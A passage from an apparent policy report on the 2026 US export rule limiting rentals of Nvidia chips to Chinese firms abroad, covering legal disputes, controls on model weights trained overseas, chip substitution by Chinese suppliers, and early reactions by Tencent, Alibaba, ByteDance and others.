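| Datasection adds B300s in Japan and rents 5,080 to Tencent | No | Yes |
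| Oracle adds chips in Malaysia and rents 36,000 B200s to ByteDance | No, if the supplier meets the reporting requirements | Yes |
| A ByteDance subsidiary buys one B200 in Malaysia | Yes | Not applicable |

Oracle is exempt in the fourth row because its headquarters are in the United States, but the exemption covers only the import. An American company has no special right to serve ByteDance. The rule still does not cover rentals inside the United States.

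### Were the earlier rentals lawful?

BIS also used the rule to make claims about the legal status of data centers that Chinese companies were already using. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable". If they are correct, a company that complies with the new rule could still face legal trouble over chips exported earlier, because restrictions stay with a chip after an illegal export. General Prohibition 10 would then apply to lenders, repair firms and later buyers that knew about the illegal export.

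Operators that rented to Chinese companies have good arguments that the rentals were legal. BIS said publicly in 2009 that providing computing power was not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. In May 2025 it told data centers that training models for Chinese companies might need a license if they knew of a weapons or military-intelligence use. That condition would have been pointless if every such rental already needed a license. In November 2026 BIS described its rule as "establishing new restrictions" and gave existing services 90 days to apply. The rule also added a new section to the regulations, which usually isn't necessary if something is already prohibited.

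BIS has some arguments too, though the published rules support them less clearly. One depends on the word "for". BIS wrote in its May 2026 guidance that the headquarters test applies when chips are "for" Chinese-headquartered entities, and it used the same word in November to describe the law as it already stood. If Aolani ordered 36,000 chips because ByteDance had agreed to use them, the chips were arguably "for" ByteDance in the ordinary sense of the word. On that reading, Nvidia would have needed a license to supply Aolani, and the promise not to enforce the Diffusion Rule would not have helped.

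But BIS hasn't used the word consistently. The first sentence of the same guidance refers to exports "to" such entities, and so does the regulation that BIS amended in January 2026. "To" suggests the company that receives the chip. An operator reading the January text would have had little reason to think that Nvidia's need for a license depended on where the operator's customers were headquartered.

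BIS could also argue that a rental changes a chip's end user, which counts as a transfer within a country. In an ordinary cloud service, the operator runs the machines and can move a customer's work from one to another, so the operator naturally seems to be the chips' user. But if ByteDance leases particular servers for years, installs its own software on them and keeps everyone else out, ByteDance looks much more like the user. The 2009 opinion offers less protection for such a lease, because BIS was asked about shared machines.

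If the customer paid for the hardware and could claim it, as the records on Megaspeed suggest in Alibaba's case, BIS could argue that the rental was a disguised purchase. BIS wouldn't need a new theory about cloud computing to argue this, because a sale to a Chinese company through a front would have needed a license since November 2023.

The companies have a weaker case in the separate dispute over purchases made during the year of doubt. The headquarters test expressly covered purchases from the start, and BIS never announced that it had dropped the test. A seller that supplied a ByteDance subsidiary after May 2025 could say that BIS had seemed to suspend the requirement, and that might persuade officials to reduce a penalty.

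### What could settle these questions

License decisions will probably give the first evidence of how the rule works in practice, since existing services need an answer by 17 February 2027. The rule will allow large rentals under supervision if BIS approves them on condition that operators identify users and report what those users train, but it will effectively ban them if BIS refuses nearly all applications or leaves them undecided past the deadline. BIS doesn't publish individual decisions, but a publicly listed operator such as Datasection would have to tell investors if it lost its largest customer.

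License decisions apply to future service and won't establish whether the old rentals were legal. A penalty case against an operator would be more useful, especially one about an ordinary commercial rental with no smuggling or false paperwork, because BIS would have to identify which export or transfer needed a license and when it took place. Even a settlement would show BIS's legal theory, but it wouldn't prove the theory right, since companies often settle to end a case. A prosecution of Megaspeed might reveal much less, because it could address only whether chips went to China and not whether the rentals were legal.

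BIS itself could clear up part of the matter by withdrawing the 2009 opinion or explaining which kinds of lease it covers. It could do this when it responds to the public comments, which are due by 19 January.

A court would make the final decision, but may not do so for a long time. The Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law on which BIS bases its export rules, exempts those rules from the statute that companies normally use to challenge federal regulations. An operator would more likely raise its objections while defending itself against a penalty. The judge might then have to decide whether a chip's end use or end user has changed because ByteDance now sends it work, even though the chip has the same owner and stays in the same rack.

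If the answer is no, the earlier rentals were probably lawful, and BIS would lose much of its new control over chips that are already abroad. An operator with a full data center could then serve ByteDance until its hardware became obsolete, unless Congress passed a law on remote access. BIS would keep its control over new chips, because shipping a B200 from the United States to Malaysia is an export under any definition, and BIS can deny the license based on who will use the chip.

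## Whether models trained abroad escape control

BIS can block the export of a B200 to Malaysia because of who will use it. But a model that ByteDance trains on such chips is a file of weights, which doesn't have to stay in Malaysia. Whether the model escapes control depends on the kind of control: legal power over the weights, an operator's or host government's power over a running cluster, Washington's power to deny a company its next training run, or Beijing's power over the company.

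The United States now has almost no legal control over weights trained abroad. An operator can shut down a cluster, but that doesn't recover a model already transferred out of it. Washington can still influence later training runs by controlling access to chips, but this takes time. Beijing keeps most of its power over ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent wherever they train.

### The control on weights that BIS never enforced

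The US government once wrote a control on model weights. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added export control classification number (ECCN) 4E091 to the US list of controlled technology. The entry covered the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, including any later rounds of training, and sending them to any country would have required a license. Companies headquartered in the United States and 18 allies and partners could mostly have used an exemption, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarize it, but BIS would by default have refused a Chinese company.

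BIS used training computation as a rough measure of a model's ability and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. It did not control models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations because copies were already stored all over the world. DeepSeek's V3 used about 4% of that. The 36,000 B200s planned for ByteDance could perform 10^26 operations in about five weeks.

Open weights were exempt. BIS knew of no open model that had passed 10^26 operations, and it thought that small companies and safety researchers gained more from open models than the United States lost. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since nobody would have reason to steal them. So if Alibaba had published a very strong Qwen model, ByteDance's closed models up to roughly the same level would have become exempt. Oddly, the exemption for open weights also meant that a company that needed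 a license to send its weights privately from Johor to Beijing could have published them worldwide without one.

The rule would also have limited some rentals before any model existed. To import chips under the exemption for allies, a Japanese operator such as Datasection would have had to certify that it wouldn't rent Tencent enough computing power to train a model covered by ECCN 4E091, unless BIS approved.

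None of this took effect in practice, because Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler told BIS not to enforce the rule, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule then removed ECCN 4E091 but still applied US law worldwide to advanced chips made abroad.

### Does a controlled chip make a controlled model?

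US export law covers Nvidia's Taiwanese-made chips partly through the foreign direct product rule (§ 734.9 of the export regulations), which applies because the factories use American technology.

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the idea to AI by treating a data center as a factory, the accelerators as its "major components," and the weights as its product. A new paragraph, § 734.9(l), put weights under US law if they met the definition of ECCN 4E091 and were produced by controlled chips outside the United States. If ByteDance had trained such a model on B200s in Malaysia, it would have needed a US license to copy the weights to Beijing. Finishing the training on Huawei chips would not have removed that requirement, because BIS specified that further training on other hardware did not change the model's legal status.

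Without ECCN 4E091, it is hard to argue that US law covers such a model. US export law generally applies to an item if it is in the United States, is of American origin, contains enough controlled American content, or falls under the foreign direct product rule. Weights that ByteDance trains in Malaysia are not in the United States or of American origin, and they contain no part of the chip. The remaining possibility is the foreign direct product rule, but each of its paragraphs covers only particular products or recipients. Paragraph (l) covered only weights classified under ECCN 4E091, which no longer exists.

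Even if US law covered models trained abroad, that alone would not restrict them. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains in § 734.9 that many transactions in foreign-made items covered by US law need no license.

The actions of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also suggest that training on a controlled chip doesn't by itself bring a model under US law. If it already did, BIS would hardly have needed a new paragraph in 2025 to do so. The *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) covered the supply and use of chips and help with training, but it didn't create a license requirement for moving the finished weights.

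Training on smuggled chips probably doesn't change a model's export-control status. The company can face penalties for dealing in illegally exported hardware, but those restrictions apply to the chips, not to models trained on them.

Training inside the United States is different because the weights start out there. If ByteDance trains a model on Oracle's servers in Texas, ordinary export law covers sending the weights abroad, unless ByteDance publishes them. But with ECCN 4E091 gone, the export would usually need a license only for a blacklisted recipient or for a military or weapons use. The 2025 rule would have been stricter. It warned American cloud companies that they could be aiding a violation if they trained a large model for a Chinese company's US subsidiary and handed over the weights without asking where the weights would go.

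BIS could write another control on model weights without waiting for Congress. It would be much harder to enforce than a control on server racks, which weigh more than a ton, because model weights can be sent over the internet.

### How easily weights move

Take a model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each:

10^12 parameters × 1 byte = 1 terabyte = 8×10^12 bits

8×10^12 bits ÷ 10^10 bits per second = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

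The second line assumes a connection of 10 gigabits a second, which is modest for a data center. Connections into China may be slower, but even at a tenth of that speed, copying the file would take a little over two hours. The file also fits on a pocket-sized drive.

| What the company copies | Size | Time at 10 gigabits per second | Time at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at one byte per parameter | 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours |
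| Weights at two bytes per parameter | 2 terabytes | 27 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| Everything needed to resume training | About 14 terabytes | 3 hours | 31 hours |

The last row is larger because a training program also keeps a record of recent adjustments to each parameter. A company needs that record to resume an interrupted training run smoothly, but not to use the model.

A data center operator would have trouble spotting the transfer of a model's weights. The text used to train a large model can exceed 100 terabytes, and video takes up far more, so one encrypted terabyte leaving the data center would not stand out. Developers also save copies of the weights throughout training in case something fails, and it is sensible to keep some of them at another site.

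To keep a one-terabyte file from leaving for 90 days by restricting outgoing traffic, the operator would have to limit the customer to about one megabit per second. That might be enough for a customer that only returned short text answers, but not for one generating video. ByteDance would also have little reason to sign a contract with such a limit, because it is paying for the cluster partly to develop its own models.

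The cap would not fully keep a model's abilities abroad, because a company can have a strong model write out answers and train another model on them, a method called distillation. At one megabit per second, a company could send about 250 billion tokens of text to China in 90 days. A model trained on that text would probably be weaker than the original but could still be useful.

### What an operator can see

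How much an operator knows depends mostly on what it rents out.

| Arrangement | What the operator normally sees | What it normally doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Space for the customer's own machines | Electricity use and total network traffic | Nearly everything the machines do |
| Whole servers, running the customer's software | Also the condition of the hardware and the traffic between servers | Programs, data and weights |
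| A general cloud service | Also accounts, hours and storage used | The contents, unless it inspects them |
| A managed training service | Often the training settings, the data and the saved weights | What the customer will do with the model |

Tan observes that cloud companies could technically monitor customers' work but generally say they don't. This fits general cloud services better than the leases that matter here, because a company like ByteDance typically installs its own software on the servers it leases and controls the passwords. Nvidia's recent chips can also keep data encrypted while they process it, which is meant to prevent even the machine's owner from reading it.

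An operator can usually tell from outside whether a data center is running a big training run or serving users, because training uses power more steadily. But the operator can't tell from electricity use whether the model will make advertisements or look for flaws in software. It also can't easily tell whether an encrypted file leaving the building contains model weights or something else, such as training data.

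American rules have focused mainly on who the customer is. A data center operator can investigate who owns its customers, as the November 2026 rule requires, and still not know that a finished model has been transferred out of the data center.

### "Rented chips can be switched off"

This is the most appealing argument for renting as a safer alternative to selling. Spelled out, it has four premises:

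1. The operator can stop a customer's work at any time.
2. The operator will stop it if Washington asks.
3. Washington will know in time that it should ask.
4. Stopping the work takes away what the customer has gained.

If all four are true, renting chips to ByteDance carries little risk, because the United States can always reverse the decision.

The first premise is true. An operator can disable an account, disconnect the network or cut the electricity.

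The second is less certain. Washington can threaten to withhold future chips, but Aolani's data centers in Malaysia are also subject to Malaysian law and to contracts with customers. The Malaysian government can order a data center to close, a more direct power than any BIS has. It could also object to a shutdown that Washington wanted, especially if the customer had broken no Malaysian law. Malaysia would have to weigh the investment and jobs the data centers bring against its relations with the United States.

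The third premise requires a lot of foresight. Developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it after training, and an outside government that relies on the operator for information would know much less. It might notice a large training run under way and ask the operator to stop it as a precaution, but that request would be based on the run's size, with no particular evidence of danger.

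The fourth premise fails once a model is finished. Suppose ByteDance begins a 90-day training run in Malaysia on 1 January and copies the model's weights to Beijing in early April. If American officials decided in June that the model was dangerous, and the operator shut off the cluster the same afternoon, ByteDance would still have the weights in Beijing.

An earlier shutdown might not help much more. If the operator cuts off the run on day 60, ByteDance can continue training the partly finished model on other chips, provided it has been copying its saved work home. It would lose only the work since the last copy, perhaps a few hours, though finishing on a smaller or slower cluster could take much longer.

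Tan describes a cutoff as a way to curtail China's AI capacity quickly. This narrower claim holds even if no trained model can be recovered, because it concerns computing power. A shutdown can't undo the risks of earlier access, but it can stop work in progress and interrupt services that run on the cluster. If ByteDance serves users of its video creator Dreamina from Malaysia, they might wait longer or lose access until the company finds other machines.

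### Older models and the next training run

Supporters of renting can reply that a finished model soon becomes outdated. If Washington can keep ByteDance from training a successor, the copy in Beijing will matter less every year.

The 2025 Diffusion Rule would have let approved data center companies hold a set amount of computing power in each country outside the group of close allies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose amounts that matched clusters about 12 months, or one generation, behind what it expected the most advanced models to need. The limit would have risen from 633 million TPP (total processing performance) in early 2025 (about 40,000 H100s) to 5.06 billion in 2027 (about 320,000). BIS therefore expected that just staying a year behind would take eight times as much computing power after two years.

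The cluster planned for ByteDance comes to about 1.3 billion TPP, roughly the limit BIS had set for the third quarter of 2025. The BIS limit for the end of 2026 was more than three times as high. These limits were projections, and better training methods can make up for some missing hardware, but the increase suggests that a company unable to expand beyond one such cluster would fall behind quickly.

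American power is strongest over access to chips. The United States can't recall a trained model, but it can refuse licenses for new chips and make data center operators reluctant to serve Chinese customers. These measures work slowly, since chips already installed abroad can keep running for years, and they affect only part of a Chinese company's computing power. Tencent's warning that its next models would probably take longer to train is a sign that the measures work to some degree.

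The strength of this reply depends on which risk worries Washington. In commercial competition, older models lose customers to newer ones. Older models also lose value in many military uses, where the aim is to have a better system than the opponent. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so after a better model appears. BIS similarly warned in 2025 that a terrorist group with an advanced model's weights could have the model's abilities permanently. Defenses may improve, and software companies can fix the flaws that an old model can find, but people's vulnerability to biological weapons is harder to fix.

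The owner of an older model can also keep it useful cheaply, by connecting it to a search engine for current information or by training it further on a narrow subject, which takes far fewer chips than the original run. The model can also write code and practice problems for its successor. None of this replaces a large new training run, but the model loses value more slowly than it drops in the rankings.

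### Open release

Alibaba gives up most of its control over a Qwen model when it publishes it. Anyone can download the weights, change them and run them on their own hardware. The Irish Times reported that developers outside China have adopted Qwen widely for this reason. Existing copies would keep working even if Alibaba removed the files from its website, and no operator, host government or export agency could switch them off.

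The three companies differ in how much they publish. Alibaba has released many Qwen models but kept some of its strongest, such as Qwen3-Max, closed. Tencent has published several Hunyuan models, including Hunyuan-Large in 2024. ByteDance mostly sells access to Doubao without releasing the weights, though it published a smaller language model, Seed-OSS, in 2025. Tencent's licenses for some Hunyuan models exclude users in the European Union, so Tencent could sue users there, but they can still download the models.

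Open release favors controlling chips over controlling weights. If Alibaba intends to publish a model anyway, a rule about sending the weights to China is pointless, and Washington can affect the outcome only before or during training. But American developers and researchers also benefit from Qwen, so a control that prevents a Chinese open model hurts them too. Publication also helps security in one way, because outsiders can test what an open model can do more thoroughly than they can test one whose weights are kept closed in Beijing.

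### Running the model on Chinese chips

A model trained on Nvidia chips can run on other chips, such as Huawei's Ascend accelerators. Its weights are numbers that engineers can copy over, though they have to adapt the software that does the calculations. This is much less work than adapting a large training system, because running a model leaves its weights unchanged and needs fewer chips to work together.

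The minimum number of chips needed to run a model depends on their memory. Huawei's Ascend 910C has 128 gigabytes, so a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter needs at least 16 of them to hold the weights, and somewhat more to handle users' requests. Engineers may first have to convert the weights to another number format, since the 910C doesn't support every format that a Blackwell chip does, and a careless conversion can make the answers a little worse. A few dozen Ascends in a Chinese data center would be enough to run a model trained in Malaysia for a small group, such as a research institute or a military unit, though serving millions of people would take many more.

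This weakens the switch-off argument further, because a cutoff abroad wouldn't affect a copy that runs on Huawei hardware at home.

The US claims jurisdiction over the chips in that arrangement. BIS presumes that Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D are subject to US export rules anywhere in the world, according to Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related to Artificial Intelligence*. In BIS's view, a company that uses them risks violating those rules even if it operates only in China. This may deter a Malaysian operator that wants to keep buying from Nvidia, but it has done little to stop Chinese companies from using Ascends at home, where their government encourages it.

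### Data that has to stay in China

Chinese rules on private data keep some training in China, but they are a little more flexible than the flat ban industry insiders described to the Financial Times. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 lets a company send some personal data abroad after a government security assessment, or under a standard contract or certification. But approval is slow and uncertain, and may not be worth seeking for a bank's customer records or a hospital's files.

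The limit matters less for the first stage of training, which relies heavily on public text, code and images, than for later stages, when a company wants to learn from its own users. ByteDance, for example, has a huge record of Doubao conversations in China. It would have to leave much of it there or remove the personal details before using it in Malaysia.

Where Chinese law bars data from leaving the country, a company that wants to train a model on that data has to bring the model to China. Alibaba, for example, can train a general model in Southeast Asia, copy the weights to China and finish training it there on a client's records. Chinese data law therefore gives the companies an ordinary business reason to bring weights home, apart from any wish to put them beyond American reach.

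### Beijing's power over the companies

Beijing has no authority over Aolani or Datasection, but it doesn't need any to get a model from ByteDance. ByteDance holds the passwords, and its headquarters, much of its staff and most of its revenue are in China. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges Chinese organizations to assist with intelligence work. If the authorities asked ByteDance for a copy of a model it had trained in Malaysia, the company would be in a poor position to refuse. There is no public evidence that this has happened with a model trained abroad.

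Beijing can use the same power to restrain the companies. Regulators stopped ByteDance from putting Nvidia chips in new Chinese data centers, and they could order it to give up foreign data centers. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public has to register it with the authorities and meet their rules on content, wherever it trained the model. In 2020 Beijing added recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted technology exports, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. It could similarly restrict exports of model weights and forbid Alibaba to publish its best models.

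Training abroad weakens this control slightly. Some of ByteDance's researchers work in Singapore and the United States, where Chinese officials can't simply summon them, and subsidiaries in those countries must also obey local courts. But even when the chips are in Johor, those researchers work for a company whose senior managers answer to Beijing.

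## What happens when access is cut

ByteDance can keep a model it trained in Malaysia, but it needs more chips to train the next one, and the November 2026 rule makes those chips harder to rent. By 5 December the rule had been in force for 16 days, which is enough time to change contracts and budgets but far too little to affect the quality of Chinese models. Most of the effects reported so far are executives' forecasts or plans described by unnamed sources.

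### Deals that have ended

Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, dropped a $150 million deal for access to Blackwell chips in Indonesia the week BIS announced the rule, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. That amount would rent about 5,500 B200s for a year at the price Datasection's customer agreed to pay, but an operator can rent out only about 330 without a license.

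In late November the data center company DayOne told lenders it was ending its contracts with Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, according to ChinaTechNews' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026). Speedmatrix had rented 18 megawatts, enough to power roughly 11,000 Blackwell chips. The US government had just blacklisted Megaspeed, so DayOne might have ended the contracts even without the new rule.

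Chinese companies are also losing a legal source of chips. ABC News reports that Nvidia is "no longer shipping" the H200, although Washington had approved some sales to China. Nvidia toughened its stance after Jensen Huang's resignation, so it will be hard to separate the effects of the rule from those of Nvidia's own decisions.

Nobody has reported a cancellation of ByteDance's planned cluster with Aolani or of Datasection's contracts with its unnamed customer. Services that were already running can continue until 17 February 2027 without a license.

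### What Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance expect

On 18 November, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China." He told investors that Chinese companies would have less advanced computing power whether they rented it or built it abroad, and that Tencent's next model might take longer to release, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027*. Lau gave no new release date.

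Tencent was short of chips before the rule. In August, Dowson Tong, who runs its cloud business, wrote in an internal magazine that a severe shortage of computing power had slowed its model training and products, according to 每经网's *腾讯高管回应“腾讯做AI慢了”质疑* (2026). He also said Tencent had rebuilt its Hunyuan model several times. If the next Hunyuan model is late, the rule may be only one of the reasons.

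Reuters reported the first budget figures on 2 December, in a story AsiaOne republished as *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). One source said Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027. Two sources said Tencent might give Chinese suppliers up to half of its whole Nvidia budget. That budget also includes rented chips and other equipment, so half of the 30 billion, or 15 billion yuan, is only a rough guide to how much might move. If Tencent lost access to Nvidia chips altogether, most of the money would go to Chinese suppliers.

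Tencent spent far more than this on equipment and buildings in 2026, with capital expenditure of 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter alone. For 2027, one of Reuters' sources expects total spending to fall, while Tencent executive James Mitchell told investors that cash payments would stay near their peak. Both could be right, because a company may pay for equipment well before or after it records the expense.

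Alibaba had planned to spend more than Tencent on Nvidia hardware abroad. In September it set a target of 20 gigawatts of data center capacity worldwide by 2032 (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba targets 20 GW of global data-center capacity by 2032*). On 19 November chief executive Eddie Wu said Alibaba might lower the target and reduce its capital expenditure somewhat, while investing more actively in Chinese computing power (钛媒体, *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*). Alibaba also warned that the rule could affect its expansion abroad, but was still assessing the consequences.

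Alibaba's 20-gigawatt target was extremely ambitious to begin with. Everlyn and colleagues count a little over 24 gigawatts in all the data centers in China together. Alibaba might have missed the target anyway, and because the target also covers data centers in China, a lower number wouldn't show how much Alibaba had cut abroad.

Wu expects the cloud business to grow by 30% to 45% next year, compared with 53% in the latest quarter. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) reports that he linked this forecast to the export rules and uncertain supply. But Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* says the target "remains" at that level, which suggests that Alibaba had set it earlier. It is therefore unclear how much of the slowdown Wu blames on the export rules.

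ByteDance is private and holds no earnings calls, so less is known about its plans. Two of Reuters' sources said, without giving amounts, that it would spend more on its own AI chips and keep buying from Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer. All three companies are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule before deciding how much money to move.

### Delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

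Citing insiders, *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports more specific problems at two smaller developers. Z.ai had wanted to release GLM-5.5 in November and now aims for the end of the year, but American restrictions could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot's flagship models have come about six months apart. If the company loses all its computing power abroad, the next gap could be 12 months or more, which would delay Kimi K4 until at least mid-2027.

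Only Z.ai's delay has already happened, and the rule can hardly be its main cause, because a model due in November should have finished most of its training before the 19th. A shortage of chips may still have contributed, since Nvidia had been restricting its Asian customers since July. Cornelißen names new protections against distillation as another cause.

Losing access to overseas chips would probably hurt Moonshot more than it would hurt ByteDance, Alibaba or Tencent. Overseas Nvidia chips were reportedly crucial to Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, and the company has no chip unit like Alibaba's T-Head. Tencent and ByteDance can also shift chips from other work to a training run they consider urgent. A 12-month gap at Moonshot would therefore be a poor estimate of the delay at ByteDance.

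Moonshot has looked for chips elsewhere. In early November, before the rule, it was reportedly seeking Nvidia capacity from European cloud companies (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). The rule now restricts large rentals in Europe too. Bloomberg reported on documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers in China with banned B300 chips. Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*).

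Thirty-two servers would normally hold 256 chips. Those chips would need more than two years to perform 1.6×10^25 FLOP, a rough guess at the compute used in the first stage of K3's training. One such deal would replace very little of what Moonshot used abroad, though smugglers have brought far more than 256 chips into China.

| Company | What has happened | What it expects or is considering |
|---|---|---|
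| Tencent | Proposed Oracle lease collapsed before the rule | Later next model; up to half of its Nvidia budget moved |
| Alibaba | US blacklisted its subsidiary Apex | Lower data center target; more T-Head chips |
| ByteDance | No cancellation reported | More spending on its own chips |
| Moonshot | Dropped a $150 million deal in Indonesia | Up to a year or more between flagship models |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.5 fell behind schedule | Release at year-end or later |

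### Whether Chinese chips can replace the rented ones

Chinese chips are already good enough for much inference. Mitchell said they ran Tencent's Hy4 flash model efficiently and produced far more text than Tencent had expected a year earlier. A company that moves inference to Chinese chips can save its Nvidia chips for training. But Chinese companies were already doing this in 2025, so they have less inference left to move.

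Alibaba makes the boldest claim about training. Wu said Alibaba was already training the next Qwen model on its own chips, and that the chips would fully support very large training runs by the first quarter of 2027. He expects T-Head to supply the vast majority of Alibaba's new AI chips after 2027. T-Head's newest chip, the Zhenwu V900, is also due to go on sale in the first quarter of 2027.

Wu had a reason to reassure investors that day, and "using" a chip for training can mean anything from small experiments to a complete run. Still, he gave a date only months away, and a company planning to abandon the effort would have little reason to do that.

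The larger obstacle is chip supply. At the price Datasection agreed to pay for B300 servers, Tencent's 30 billion yuan would buy about 70,000 B300s. Half of those would provide between a fifth and more than half of the computing power IFP expects from Huawei's entire output in 2026. Alibaba and ByteDance want more Chinese chips too. Other Chinese companies make accelerators, but Reuters' sources said Chinese production as a whole couldn't keep up with demand.

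BIS has also made it harder for Chinese designers to get their chips manufactured. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, also makes chips for some of these designers. Until 19 November, it could produce a Chinese-designed chip without a license if it determined itself that the chip was too weak to fall under US controls. Under the new rule, BIS presumes that advanced chips designed by these customers are controlled.

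TSMC has therefore told staff to halt affected orders for chips made with 16-nanometer or finer processes unless the customer has a license, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Finer processes fit more circuits into the same area, and most leading AI chips use 7 nanometers or less. Chinese designers can generally still order 28- and 40-nanometer chips, but without the fast memory and advanced packaging that AI chips need. One source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers had access to TSMC's 7-nanometer process until the rule took effect. The suspension also threatens supplies of chips for phones, televisions and cars, according to Morales's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* (2026).

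So the same rule increases demand for Chinese AI chips and stops Chinese designers from having them made at TSMC, one of the few companies that could. Designers who lose access to TSMC will turn to SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, which has had trouble expanding its output. In 2027 the extra spending on Chinese chips may mostly raise prices and lengthen waiting lists.

A company also needs more Chinese chips than Nvidia chips to do the same work. By Epoch AI's rating, four or five of Huawei's Ascend 950s would match one B200. Each chip needs electricity and network connections, and making it takes up some of SMIC's scarce capacity.

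### A slowdown first, stronger chipmakers later

Feith predicted that a cutoff would preserve America's lead, while Nvidia warned that it would help Huawei. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because spending can shift from Nvidia to Huawei in a month, but new chip factories take years to build.

Zakaria's estimate of China's computing power gives a rough idea of how long the shortage could last. About a third of that power comes from rented chips, a third from foreign chips in China and a third from Chinese chips. If Chinese companies lost all their rented chips, they would need a stock of Chinese-made chips twice as large as they would otherwise have had to make up for the loss. If the cutoff made that stock 20% larger than it would have been after one year, 44% larger after two, and so on, this would take almost four years. If the extra growth were 40% a year, it would take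 about two.

This calculation assumes that the cutoff is complete and that all three sources would otherwise have grown at similar rates. It also counts each operation on a Chinese chip as equal to one on an Nvidia chip, which overstates how useful Chinese chips are for training. The real shortage could last longer if SMIC can't expand, or be much milder if BIS approves many rentals.

Company executives expect a similar slowdown and recovery. Lau said that the American embargo would slow AI but that Chinese suppliers would catch up, according to 财新网's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026). Wu thinks Alibaba's cloud growth will return to more than 50% in the second half of 2028 as Chinese chips become more plentiful. Executives have reason to tell investors that a problem is temporary, but both admitted that it would hurt at first.

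Better methods could shorten the slowdown. Lau said computing efficiency in training and inference was doubling every year. If so, a company that lost a third of its chips could, after about seven months, get as much done as it did before the loss. It would still be behind where it would have been with all its chips, and its American competitors would be improving at the same time.

Much of the growth predicted for Chinese chipmakers would have happened without the rule. T-Head presented the V900 in September, two months before the rule, and Huawei was already Tencent's largest Chinese chip supplier in 2026. Only growth beyond those earlier plans would support Nvidia's warning. Three of Reuters' sources also expect Chinese cloud companies to invest less in AI overall, so Chinese chipmakers may get a larger share of a smaller budget.

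### Who enforces the rule

BIS now has to review rentals to Chinese companies and shipments to five more countries, although the Government Accountability Office had already found that BIS struggled to police hardware. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions whether BIS has the capacity and points out that the rule does not specify how officials will measure success. No license decision under the rule appears to be public yet.

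Companies have done most of the enforcement. Within days of the rule, Moonshot gave up its Indonesian deal and sellers reportedly refused to supply operators with Chinese customers. TSMC now looks more closely at its customers' locations, parent companies, major shareholders, packaging firms and shipping routes. It also applies these checks to orders placed through subsidiaries and intermediaries elsewhere.

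A data center operator has to make similar inquiries about whoever uses its chips over a network. A landlord such as DayOne can check the operator that rents the building, but usually can't see that operator's customers. If the lease is ended, somebody still has to move the servers, and investigators could lose track of them during the move.

Companies are cautious largely because they don't know how strict BIS will be. If BIS punishes a well-known operator early in 2027, they will probably stay careful even if the agency has few inspectors. If a year passes without a penalty, some operators will start taking on Chinese customers again, and BIS will then need the staff to catch them.

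Bureaucracy Times notes that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence for singling out Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Megaspeed investigation probably explains Malaysia and Singapore, and reporters have linked Chinese developers to clusters in Indonesia and Thailand. Brazil is harder to explain. BIS may have wanted to act before Chinese developers moved there, but the Philippines, where Aolani is about to install more than 10,000 chips, seems at least as urgent.

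### How governments have reacted

Singapore has been fairly cooperative. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the country could facilitate American checks on how companies use AI chips and would not let them circumvent export controls, according to The Straits Times. American inspectors depend on this cooperation because Singapore doesn't enforce US export controls itself.

The data center law Malaysia is considering could help BIS find out who uses the chips, but it could also let Malaysia decide for itself which customers to accept. The Japanese government's position is less clear. Japan has less to object to because it is not among the five countries.

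China's Commerce Ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). A Foreign Ministry spokesman said China would "do what is necessary" to protect its rights. Restrictions on rare earths are the obvious possibility, since they led both governments to suspend measures in 2025. A similar deal could weaken the American rule before the effects of a long cutoff are known.

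### What to watch in 2027

The two most useful measurements would be how far Chinese models are behind American ones and how many AI chips Chinese factories deliver. The gap between models is best measured by how many months a Chinese model takes to match an American one on the same tests. Release dates can mislead because a company can keep to its schedule by releasing a weaker model. For chips, deliveries matter more than orders or budgets.

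| | Chinese chip deliveries grow faster than earlier plans | Deliveries grow no faster |
|---|---|---|
| **Chinese models fall further behind** | Both predictions are right | The cutoff slows models without building up chipmakers |
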